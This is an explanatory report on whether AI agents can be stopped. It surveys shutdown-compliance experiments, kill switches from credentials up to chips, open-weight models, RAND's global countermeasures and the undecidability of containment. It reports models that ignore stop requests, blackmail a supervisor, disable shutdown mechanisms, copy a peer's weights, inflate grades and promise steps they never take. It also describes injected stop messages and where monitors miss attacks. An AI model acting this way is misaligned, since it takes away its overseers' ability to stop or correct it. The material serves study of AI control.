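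Disobedience rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 disobeyed at most 0.3% of requests in every setting, while Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, disobeyed 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. The effect of wording also varied by setting. Qwen disobeyed "Stop now, please" 18% of the time in the developers' sessions but less than 4% of the time on Terminal-Bench 2, where it most often disobeyed the message about a breakdown, at 27%. In a smaller check of 19 models on SWE-bench tasks, with only the plain request and no signature, Claude Sonnet 5 disobeyed 44% of the time, while two other models from the same company, Opus 5 and Fable 5, never did. A good result for one model in one setting is therefore weak evidence about other models or settings.

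A low rate of disobedience matters more when there are more agents to stop. If the trip agent disobeyed one request in 300, the traveller could press "stop" again, although the tests don't show whether that would work because they gave each agent only one request. At that rate, an operator who told ten thousand instances to stop at once could expect about thirty to try to continue.

These tests also had the agents continue a recording instead of running live, so a reply of "stop" doesn't show that any process ended. The agents had no chance to prevent the request either, so an agent that would talk its operator out of ever asking it to stop could still get a perfect score.

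### Stop requests from strangers

An agent built on a language model receives its orders as text, along with everything else it reads, so it needs some way to tell who is giving them. *ShutdownMod* includes runs in which the requests had no signature and the agents could not check the sender. In these runs, Fable 5 disobeyed 23% of requests on Terminal-Bench 2, including 70% of the budget warnings. It had never disobeyed on that benchmark when it could check the sender. Part of the increase comes from stricter scoring, because any reply without a clear answer counted as disobedience in the unsigned runs, so the share of clear stops is easier to compare.

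The researchers also hid the message about an emergency halt in files and database results that the agent had to read for its task. In this test, the correct response was to carry on, because text in a data file has no authority over the agent.

| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | Clear stops when it could check the sender | Clear stops when it could not | Stops for a hidden message |
|---|---|---|---|
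| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 of 32 |

Six of the seven models stopped less often when they could not check the sender. DeepSeek was the exception, probably because the signed version required a more complicated reply, which it often got wrong. Without the check, the models that stopped for more than nine in ten real requests also stopped for 5 to 26 of the 32 hidden ones. The three that often ignored real requests stopped for at most 5 of the hidden ones.

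This trade-off matters because outsiders can misuse stop requests. If the trip agent obeyed every such message, a hotel could put one on its web page to keep the agent from comparing prices elsewhere. An attacker could disable an agent that guards a company's network by leaving a stop request where the agent would read it. Developers therefore have good reason to train models to distrust commands that appear in data. But a model trained this way may also ignore a stop request from its own operator, especially in an emergency, when the message is likely to be abrupt and unexpected.

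A signature can help an agent confirm that a request is genuine, provided the agent checks it. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen disobeyed about 2% of requests after receiving confirmation that they were genuine, and 29% of the rest. The agents chose whether to check, so the ones that did may have been more willing to stop anyway. The test with hidden messages was also small, with one wording and 32 attempts per model. Still, the results suggest that training a model to be more obedient is a poor substitute for giving it a way to tell whose requests it should obey.

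### Unfinished work

Another AI model sorted the disobedient replies in the signed tests by the reason the agent gave. On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common reason was suspicion, at 39%, and most of those replies came from Qwen, which rarely used the check in these cases. In the developers' sessions, the most common reason was that the task came first, at 26%. On SWE-bench Verified, about half of the disobedient replies gave no reason, and the agent kept working.

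Some agents continued after confirming that the request was genuine, which accounts for 61% of the disobedience in the developers' sessions. Kimi K3 confirmed one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its finished repair was still "unsubmitted". It also treated an order to stop at once because of the budget as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

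A good deal of this disobedience seems to come from misunderstanding the controls rather than from resistance. In the developers' sessions, 18.5% of the disobedient replies accepted the shutdown in words and then selected "postpone", without asking for more time. Among disobedient replies to "Stop now, please", the share was 46%. Such confusion is a real fault in a system that has to stop, but it is little evidence of the system's goals.

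In all three settings, the models disobeyed least when the request said that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the work. We would expect this if agents carry on mainly to finish the job, since cancellation removes the reason to finish. However, the six requests differ in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a small test of older models. When a server's welcome message told automated agents to stay out, GPT-4o-mini turned back every time. When a similar message told it to halt partway through a routine check of the server, it never did, and neither did GPT-4o. Neither model mentioned the message if it appeared among the results of a command. If it appeared in the conversation, both acknowledged it every time and then ran two or three more commands, roughly the rest of the job. Gemini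 2.5 Flash, in the same test, stopped 80% of the time. An agent can therefore notice a request without obeying it, and one that declines to start a job may still be hard to interrupt once it has begun.

Perez observes that a train resists stopping only through its momentum, whereas a sufficiently capable agent can work out how people plan to stop it and act to prevent them. Most of the failures in these tests look more like momentum, in that the agents simply went on to their next step.

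### The experiments of 2025

In an earlier experiment recounted by Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen models solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would run a script that switched it off. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems, since it could do so only by avoiding the shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

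Newer models have since replaced all three, but comparing these rates with the ones in *ShutdownMod* doesn't show that the problem has almost gone away, because the two experiments measure different things. In the maths test, nobody had told the models at the outset to accept a shutdown, and they could interfere with the script. In *ShutdownMod*, the operator gave a direct order and the agents had nothing to interfere with.

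Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to allow a shutdown, which cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the instructions added that the models should do so even with the task unfinished, Grok 4's resistance was still 67%. It fell to 2% only when the instruction took priority over everything else. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, however, reports that stricter instructions raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. The two accounts probably describe different versions of the prompt, in which case small changes to the prompt matter a lot.

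Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, replied that the models were confused about their instructions and were not trying to survive. The user had asked the models to answer the maths problems and also to accept a shutdown that made answering impossible. When told clearly that shutdown came first and how to comply, three leading models stopped resisting entirely. They complied even when told that the operator would wipe them and install a more capable system. In another version, the order to shut down came only after the model had handed in its answers, and every model complied. A model with a strong wish to continue should have resisted in these cases too.

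Schlatter's team told Live Science that neither ambiguous instructions nor survival behaviour could be the whole explanation. The disagreement is partly about what needs explaining. A model that avoids a shutdown because it would prevent it from finishing its maths is behaving as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, even without a drive to survive. In these models, a clear instruction was enough to outweigh that incentive to avoid shutdown. The DeepMind result is therefore good evidence against a fixed drive to survive, but weaker evidence against resistance in general, because operators still have to write the right instruction beforehand. That may be easy for a script they know about, but harder for the many other ways a long task can conflict with someone's wish to stop it.

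Thorstad accepts that the experiment shows some resistance in some models, but gives four reasons not to infer that future systems would resist shutdown when the result would be catastrophic:

1. The task was harmless, so the models were never choosing between stopping and causing serious damage.
2. It was a single study of a single task.
3. Most of the trouble came from one model out of thirteen, Grok 4, which already had a poor reputation for safety.
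4. Clearer instructions removed the behaviour.

The point about harm is the strongest, and it applies equally to *ShutdownMod*, where the worst an agent could have done by carrying on was fix a bug that nobody wanted fixed. The point about a single study is now weaker because later experiments have found that many models fail to stop, in several kinds of task. The point about Grok 4 holds only when the models are given instructions, since the three most capable models resisted without them. Such findings also date quickly, as Grok 4.6 was among the most obedient models in *ShutdownMod*.

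### When the agent's own future is at stake

In the best-known experiment of 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Claude 4 access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Thorstad writes that the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Perez gives blackmail rates of 79% to 96% for leading models. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* that the researchers tested 16 models, that some misbehaved against explicit instructions, and that Anthropic said it had not seen such behaviour in real use of Claude.

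The scenario resembled a thriller, with a threat, a secret and a deadline, so a model trained on a great deal of fiction might have been continuing the plot. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, a Google DeepMind team reported in March 2026 that such behaviour came largely from prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve the goal. Without that language the risk fell to almost nothing, and the team found that businesses hardly ever use it in their prompts. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

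Another experiment in 2026 tested whether models would protect a different model from shutdown. Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at two University of California campuses gave seven models jobs at a fictional AI company. Each had to grade another model or manage the files that held that model's weights, and doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody asked the models to prevent this, and Song told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the importance of the task. All seven still protected the other model at least some of the time, by raising its marks, disabling its shutdown mechanism or copying its weights elsewhere. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had worked well with the other model before. Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97% of trials.

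These are the highest rates, seen in particular conditions, and aren't typical. Models did less for a peer with which they had a hostile history, but they still did something. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually acted in the open, refusing the job and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal. Open refusal is much better than secret interference for someone trying to keep control, because they know the shutdown hasn't happened and can carry it out themselves.

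The models obstructed the task they had been given, so unfinished work cannot easily explain this behaviour. Potter and colleagues suggest other causes, including role-play, patterns in the training data, and safety training to avoid harm that the models applied too widely. They also mention a real motive to preserve models, and Rogelberg quotes their phrase "something resembling AI solidarity". That phrase goes further than the evidence, because a model that has learned from the many things people write about loyalty to colleagues could extend that loyalty to another model without any feeling of kinship. Song said that the team does not know why the models do it.

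The presence of a peer also affected how the models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown mechanism in 1% of trials when alone and in 31% when it knew of a peer. A simple wish to keep running would not explain such a large difference. Gemini 3 Flash wrote in its reasoning that its own shutdown would make the other model "lose its partner", which reads more like a fictional character's concern for a friend than a calculation about survival.

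Two newer tests try to measure self-preservation more directly. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) asks a model whether a company should replace one AI system with another. In one version the model is the system in use, and in the other it is the proposed replacement. The performance figures are the same in both, so the model should give the same advice. If it recommends itself both times, its advice depends on which system it is. Unlike the maths test, this one has no unfinished task that could also explain the result, although a model could still be playing the part it has been given, as a person does when arguing one side of a debate.

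In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) let agents decide, over several turns with a user, whether to report their own errors, give up permissions or hand their work to a replacement. Across 15 models, agents acted to protect themselves in 26.4% of runs, a figure that covers restrictions and retraining as well as shutdown. They sometimes promised a step that they never took. The rate depended strongly on the pressures in the scenario and the kind of decision.

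Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of self-preservation in *SurvAIval*, at 64%, yet in *ShutdownMod* it clearly stopped at least 98.8% of the time in every setting. An agent can therefore reliably obey direct orders and still protect itself when the decision is its own. As companies let agents manage more of their own work, agents will make more of these decisions without a direct order. The lowest rate in *SurvAIval*, 4%, belonged to a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, so a company's later models can have much lower rates.

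### Tests that look like tests

A weakness of all these experiments is that the model may realise it is being tested. To find out how obvious this was, *ShutdownMod* asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. For the two benchmarks, the average estimate was above 0.9 even before the request to stop. For the developers' sessions, it rose from 0.43 before the request to 0.79 after it, so the request itself made an ordinary session look staged. But the two models tended to overestimate the probability, giving an average of 0.81 to a separate set of transcripts from real use. The developers' sessions are therefore probably the best guide to ordinary behaviour, though the agents themselves may have judged the sessions differently.

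It is hard to say how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects the results. A model that expects people to check its conduct might stop more readily than it would in real use, in which case the tests understate the problem. But it might also treat the shutdown as an obstacle in a puzzle that it is supposed to get round, which would make it look more defiant than it is. Rajamanoharan and Nanda read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in the maths test. In a third of the runs in which the model didn't comply at once, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

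In one of Lynch and colleagues' 2026 scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro often interfered secretly with an experiment it objected to. In 12 of 20 runs, it said that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show anything in a sample this size. Lynch and colleagues also warn against reading their rates as forecasts, because they looked for failures and adjusted their scenarios until they found some. A model may have a low rate only because they hadn't found the right scenario for it.

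Evidence from real use avoids this problem but is less specific about whether agents stop when told to. Rogelberg reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 cases, or about 1 in 260, in which a system acted against its user's intentions or did something deceptive or covert. That count includes many kinds of misbehaviour besides failing to stop.

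## Can a running AI system be stopped from outside?

An AI agent needs a model, a machine to run it on, electricity, a network connection and usually somebody's account or payment card. If the agent ignores a request to stop, whoever controls one of these can take it away without the agent's agreement. How well this works depends on where the model is running and how many people have a copy of it.

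### From the payment card to the chip

In *AI Kill Switches*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in November 2026, Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues sort emergency stops by the level at which they act, from chips and buildings up to software and communications. They point out that the owner of each level has the technical means to carry out the stop, and may not be the developer. A stop at any level can be narrow or blunt. A network operator, for example, can block one address for a while or cut the connections between many. The table applies these distinctions to the trip agent.

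| Level | Who holds the switch | Narrow stop | Blunt stop | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The traveller, the bank, or the travel company | Block one card | Suspend all the company's accounts | The agent, which can still do anything that needs no account |
| Harness | The travel company | End one session | Close every session | The model, and other firms' agents |
| Access to the model | The model's provider | Suspend one customer | Withdraw the model | The harness, which may switch to another model |
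| Network | An internet provider or data-centre operator | Block one address | Disconnect a whole site | Programs on the machines at either end |
| Data centre | The building's operator | Disconnect one machine | Cut the power | Copies in other buildings |
| Chips | The chips' owner today, perhaps a manufacturer or regulator in future | Disable one chip | Disable every chip of a type | Chips without the mechanism |

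Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns. An operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue, such as the passwords, keys and card numbers that let it use other people's services. Salesforce says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. This is plausible for accounts the product manages, since the outside service refuses the login. It would not help with an account the operator doesn't know about.

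A stop at the harness can be just as narrow. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for models that work for long periods, which reviews a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. If the model seems to be bypassing a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying situations in which a model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model found that a resource had disappeared, explored other machines, and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. "Low severity" understates that behaviour, though no harm seems to have come of it.

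The option at the bottom of the table is a switch inside the chip, which some researchers want to give to people other than the owner. In a report on secure chips, the think tank CNAS (2024) proposed "operating licenses", under which a data-centre chip would work only while it held a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, suggested a faster version to Hall, in which each chip must receive a message every minute or stop working. Both designs have the advantage that the chip stops by default, so nobody needs to get an order through to it in an emergency. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches among several controls for data centres, along with limits on the connections between chips and outside measurements that reveal what kind of work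 the chips are doing.

These switches are mostly still proposals. According to Axios, versions of the licensing technology exist, but CNAS says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate. A system that can disable other people's chips would also be an attractive target for thieves and hostile governments. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) opposes the idea, but finds a limit on how many chips from small devices a buyer can join into a supercomputer much less controversial. Such a limit would restrict the building of large systems, but would not provide a way to stop one. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft of the US Chip Security Act that avoids mandatory kill switches and prohibits features that could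 disable a chip without due process.

### An agent on its developer's own machines

Stopping an AI system is easiest when the developer owns the machines, has the only copy of the weights and has no customers to consider. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for this case. As described in *Control Room*, it tracks the jobs that the company's research staff run, including training, evaluation and data processing, and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

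The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how Control Room stops a job. Whenever a job needs more text from a model, it sends a request to the software that runs the model. If a monitor decides that the job should stop, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job makes its next request, the software checks whether it still has permission to run and refuses the request if it doesn't. The stop can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions in a cache for a short time instead of looking up each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

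If Control Room breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again. Russell's coffee robot would stop itself if it disabled a switch like this.

A halt like this would probably have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Their effort continued after individual instances ended, but all of them needed OpenAI's models for every further step. If the software had refused all requests from the test, the notes and the message board would have remained, but no model would have been running to read them.

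The 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop the job, however, and noticing the problem can take much longer. According to Axios, OpenAI adopted a rule after the attack that when a monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, they must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent that takes a step every ten seconds could take 180 steps in that time. People may also fail to act on an alarm. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) mentions an alert that did not lead to the expected stop as one of OpenAI's reasons for changing its procedures. The monitors connected to Control Room can now pause a risky job themselves, which removes some of this delay.

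Monitors also miss things. OpenAI told Axios that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face last summer, but it is easier to design a monitor that catches a known incident than one that catches the next. In a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, Anthropic said it had shown its monitor 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor caught 8 of them every time and 20 of them never, so even an instant off switch that relied on the monitor would not have stopped those 20.

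When OpenAI announced Control Room, it covered all research on the company's most advanced models, and OpenAI was still extending it to other research. Customer products have separate arrangements. Control Room stops only the model's output, so an ordinary program that an agent started earlier could keep running until someone ended it.

The most important limit is that the check happens in OpenAI's own software. If an agent or a thief copied the weights to a machine elsewhere, the software on that machine would not need to check with Control Room. The halt therefore depends on containment, which OpenAI's other measures help provide. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement from 18 November, describes closed test environments during research and other safeguards added when staff and then customers use a model. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese report on the statement,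 says that OpenAI trains these models without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

### A hosted model that thousands of firms use

The travel company probably sends its requests to a model run by a provider, which serves the same model to thousands of other firms. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, so cutting the power to one building might only send the requests to another. But the provider can stop every hosted instance of the model by refusing requests in all of its buildings. Anthropic did this in June when it withdrew Claude Fable 5 from everyone. OpenAI says its public services are more centralised than its research systems and that it already has ways to take a model down in an emergency.

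That withdrawal also shows that the usual difficulty with hosted models is stopping only the right users. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that before ordering a stop, officials need to know where the incident is coming from, how to halt it with the least disruption, who controls the mechanism for doing so, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

The people who can tell which agents are malfunctioning often work for a different firm from the people who can shut them off. Suppose a faulty update makes ten of the travel company's 5,000 agents buy seats for the wrong month. The provider may see only requests from one customer. If it suspends that customer, it stops the ten agents but also interrupts the other 4,990 travellers' bookings. The travel company can see each session and could end just the ten, but the provider may be unable to reach anyone there at three in the morning.

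Feldgoise and colleagues list several ways to stop a malicious customer, including blocking an internet address, restricting access to the model, blocking a harness and disconnecting chips. A customer with a second account or a second provider would keep operating after some of these. An innocent agent would also keep running if its harness switches to another company's model when the usual one fails. To stop that agent, either the travel company has to shut down the harness or both providers have to refuse it.

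A provider can shut down a hosted model at a single point, but there isn't always a single way to stop the agents built on it. Shutting down the model is technically simple. Whether a provider would do it depends on the cost of losing thousands of customers' business and on who has the authority to decide.

### Weights that anyone can download

No equivalent stop exists for a model whose weights are public. Qwen 3.8 27B, the open-weight model in the *ShutdownMod* tests, has 27 billion weights. People often compress such models to about half a byte per weight, or roughly 13.5 gigabytes for this one. A file of that size fits on the graphics card of a good gaming computer, where the model can run without an internet connection.

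The developer can take down the download page, but that affects only people who don't have the model yet. Users run the model themselves rather than through a provider, and each controls their own harness. An owner can easily stop one copy by closing the program or turning the computer off, but stopping every copy is hard because there are many owners. If 10,000 people have a copy and 99% of them delete it when asked, 100 copies remain, and any of their owners can share the model again.

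A file does nothing until someone runs it, so authorities could instead look for the machines that run it. This has some promise for the largest open models, which need expensive data-centre chips that are much easier to find than a file. Chip licences, if they existed, would be the only switch in the table that worked on machines owned by thousands of strangers. But CNAS meant them mainly for data-centre chips, and the draft Chip Security Act excludes consumer hardware, so neither would cover a model that runs on a gaming computer.

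Blocking an agent's individual actions still works. A bank can block a card without knowing which model is using it, and an airline can cancel a suspicious booking. These measures protect one target at a time and leave the agent free to try another. They may well be enough for fraud, which banks already fight this way, but they would be a poor defence if a single success could do great harm.

Developers can't recall a model after publishing its weights, even if a danger appears later, so they have to do their safety checks before they publish. This permanence also benefits users, who need not fear that a company or government will suddenly take their model away.

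### Six obstacles to unplugging a system

At a meeting with the UK's foreign ministry, officials asked the author of *Can't we just unplug it?* whether people could simply unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. The resulting essay introduces the word "un-unpluggability" and deliberately leaves aside whether a system wants to stay on. It describes six properties, any one of which can make a system hard to stop if the system has enough of it:

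- *Rapidity*: the system has its effect before people can react, even if they have a working switch.
- *Imperceptibility*: people do not notice its growing power, or the harm it is heading towards, until too late.
- *Robustness*: it has no single point of failure, so people have to find and stop many parts.
- *Dependence*: other valuable things rely on it, so stopping it does damage.
- *Defence*: it has protection, which could be weapons, hacking ability, propaganda or the law.
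- *Expansionism*: it grows or makes copies of itself, perhaps faster than people can remove them.

Early warning and quick reactions can make up for each other. With enough warning, people can deal with something as fast as a meteorite, and with quick enough reactions, they can escape a flash flood they did not see coming. A developer with a 35-second halt still needs good monitors, because the halt can stop a fast agent only if somebody or something has noticed what the agent is doing.

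Robustness is common because engineers work hard to achieve it. According to the essay, saying that a software design has a single point of failure is a devastating criticism, and engineers explicitly plan for someone pulling out a machine's power supply. A hosted model that keeps running after a data centre loses power is working as its designers intended. The author sees no clear remedy for this robustness, since customers want reliable services.

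Copying makes a system harder to stop, as robustness does, and also lets it grow. People have seldom stopped things that spread by themselves. The essay's examples are wildfires, which often have to burn out, and invasive species, which people mostly learn to live with. An AI system that copied itself would belong in this group, but software also spreads because people copy it. Open-weight models have spread to computers around the world this way, without copying themselves.

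Dependence is a different kind of obstacle because it concerns the people around a system as much as the system itself. They could stop the system, but they would lose something. The author expects this obstacle to appear first, and thinks emotional attachment to AI companions could matter as much as economic need.

The list is useful for asking what has changed about a system. It doesn't predict which systems will become unstoppable, and the author admits that it is incomplete. A hosted model is already robust and many firms depend on it, but its provider can still turn it off. If such a model could also copy itself to machines outside the provider's control, people would lose the only way to stop every instance. The essay considers licensing and monitoring computing power as a response, but says this would probably come too late once such a system was loose. It concludes that people should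 avoid building systems they cannot unplug.

### What RAND found about global measures

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who called a local cut-off trivial, imagines an AI that has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. No known system has done this. He considers three measures that might have global reach and that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres.

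The most violent way to try to stop a running AI system from outside would be to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send an electromagnetic pulse to the ground, which could burn out electronics and damage power grids. The pulse is strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150.

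Nobody knows how much the pulses would destroy, and Vermeer thinks only a real explosion could show this. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field's strength by a factor of ten, and large data centres may be well shielded. The power grid is more vulnerable, but people need it at least as much as the AI does. If the AI survived in shielded machines or restored itself from backups, people would have crippled the computers and communications they needed to fight it. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that using the pulses may not be a viable option, and that if authorities know where the AI is running, they would do better to cut the power there.

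Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, though still very harmful. Its purpose would be to keep copies of the AI from spreading further or working together. Vermeer examines three places to intervene:

- *Routing*, the system by which networks tell each other where to send data. A shutdown would need control of nearly all the large companies that carry the world's traffic, and most of them are probably outside the United States.
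- *The domain name system*, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer considers this the more manageable target. But stored copies of the records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need names at all.
- *Physical connections*. The world has more than 1,000 internet exchange points, more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned, and many satellite and private links. Vermeer judges that disconnecting all of them in time would be physically impossible, though closing the busiest could disrupt a great deal of traffic.

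Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine, and organise this without the internet. The shutdown would also disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and the systems that run power and water supplies. An AI that needed the internet less than people do could gain an advantage over them.

The remaining measure is to use software to attack the AI. One version, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needs. Another, hunter/killer AI, would find copies of the AI and delete them. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other measures. They would also do less damage to power and communications, but nobody knows whether they are possible.

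A hunter AI would also bring back the original problem, since people would need to be able to stop it. Strict limits might leave it too weak to win, but enough freedom to win might make it uncontrollable too. A kill switch in the digital vermin would have a similar drawback, because the AI being hunted might find and use it. The hunter would have one large advantage in computing power, since its makers could give it whole data centres while the other AI had to rely on machines it had broken into. Vermeer thinks this could make up for the limits on the hunter if ability depends mainly on computing power.

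He calls the study preliminary, and some of its pessimism comes from its scope. He considered only what one country could do alone and immediately, so he shows that those measures are unreliable, not that every response would be. He argues that governments and companies that had planned together beforehand could act quickly in many places, with far less damage than a global measure would cause. He told Hall that local interventions could be enough for the incidents that have happened so far.

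## Would anyone order the shutdown in time?

The local measures that Vermeer favours work only if somebody recognises the danger in time and is willing to accept the losses from stopping the system. People usually have to judge a running system on partial evidence, and a well-known argument from computer science implies that no general method could make that judgement perfectly reliable.

### Why no checker can catch every dangerous program

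In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) imagine a checker that takes any program, together with its input, and correctly answers whether running it will harm people. A controller would then block the harmful programs and let the others run. They prove that nobody can build such a checker. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result about the halting problem, which is that no procedure can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. It goes as follows:

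1. Suppose a perfect harm checker exists.
2. Take any program T and write a new program that first runs T, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if T finishes, and does none if T runs forever.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T finishes. Since T could be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

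For example, T could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and finish only if it finds one, and the harmful step could be emptying the traveller's bank account. Whether the account is safe then depends on whether such a number exists, a question mathematicians first asked in 1742. A perfect checker would have to answer it, along with every other question that someone could write into a program this way.

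Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from programs in general to a superintelligent machine by assuming that such a machine must be able to run any program, with the state of the world as its input. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that engineers could design a machine not to run arbitrary programs. It also points out that many particular programs are easy to judge. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is predictable, and researchers have proved that a whole operating system works as specified. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about confining powerful AI, notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

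Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They say that formal proofs of correctness work only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues more hopefully that engineers could build an AI system from parts already proved safe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) answers that a proof about a fixed system does not carry over to what the system becomes after it rewrites itself. A second AI system that checked each change would need checking too.

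This is a good reason not to certify a self-modifying system only once, though its operators could still require a new check before each change. Today's agents pose a more practical problem. They run on LLMs, which nobody builds from proven parts, so their behaviour can surprise people even if it is predictable in principle.

Stopping a program does not require predicting what it will do, so none of this shows that people cannot stop one. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) mentions the case of a user manually ending a program stuck in an endless loop. An operator can also set a limit in advance. A checker can always find out whether the program in the example reaches its harmful step within a million steps by running a sealed copy for that long. Limits suit LLM agents well, because each call to the model involves a bounded amount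 of computation and the harness controls whether there is another. Programs that the agent writes and starts need their own time limits.

The theorem also sets a demanding standard for containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. Without the requirement to let it run, the task would be easy, because an operator could prevent all harm by stopping everything that nobody has proved safe, though this would also stop a great many harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people could in practice settle for a checker with a small error rate. They rule out only a perfect checker, so somebody has to decide how to respond to the warnings of an imperfect one.

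### When stopping pays

Suppose that closing a widely used AI service for ten days would cost 1 billion dollars, and that leaving it open might lead to 50 billion dollars of harm, which closing it would certainly avert. If p is the probability of the harm, closing the service is better on average when

p × 50 > 1, or p > 2%

Someone who waited until the harm was more likely than not would therefore act far too late. At a probability of 10%, the expected harm is already 5 billion dollars, five times the cost of stopping. In general, the threshold probability is the cost of stopping divided by the harm it averts.

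| Situation | Cost of stopping (billion dollars) | Harm averted, as the decision-maker counts it (billion dollars) | Stopping pays if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| The stop comes too late to avert half the harm | 1 | 25 | 4% |
| Hospitals and banks have come to rely on the service | 5 | 50 | 10% |
| The developer decides, and would pay for only a tenth of the harm | 1 | 5 | 20% |
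| The same developer would also lose customers to a rival | 3 | 5 | 60% |

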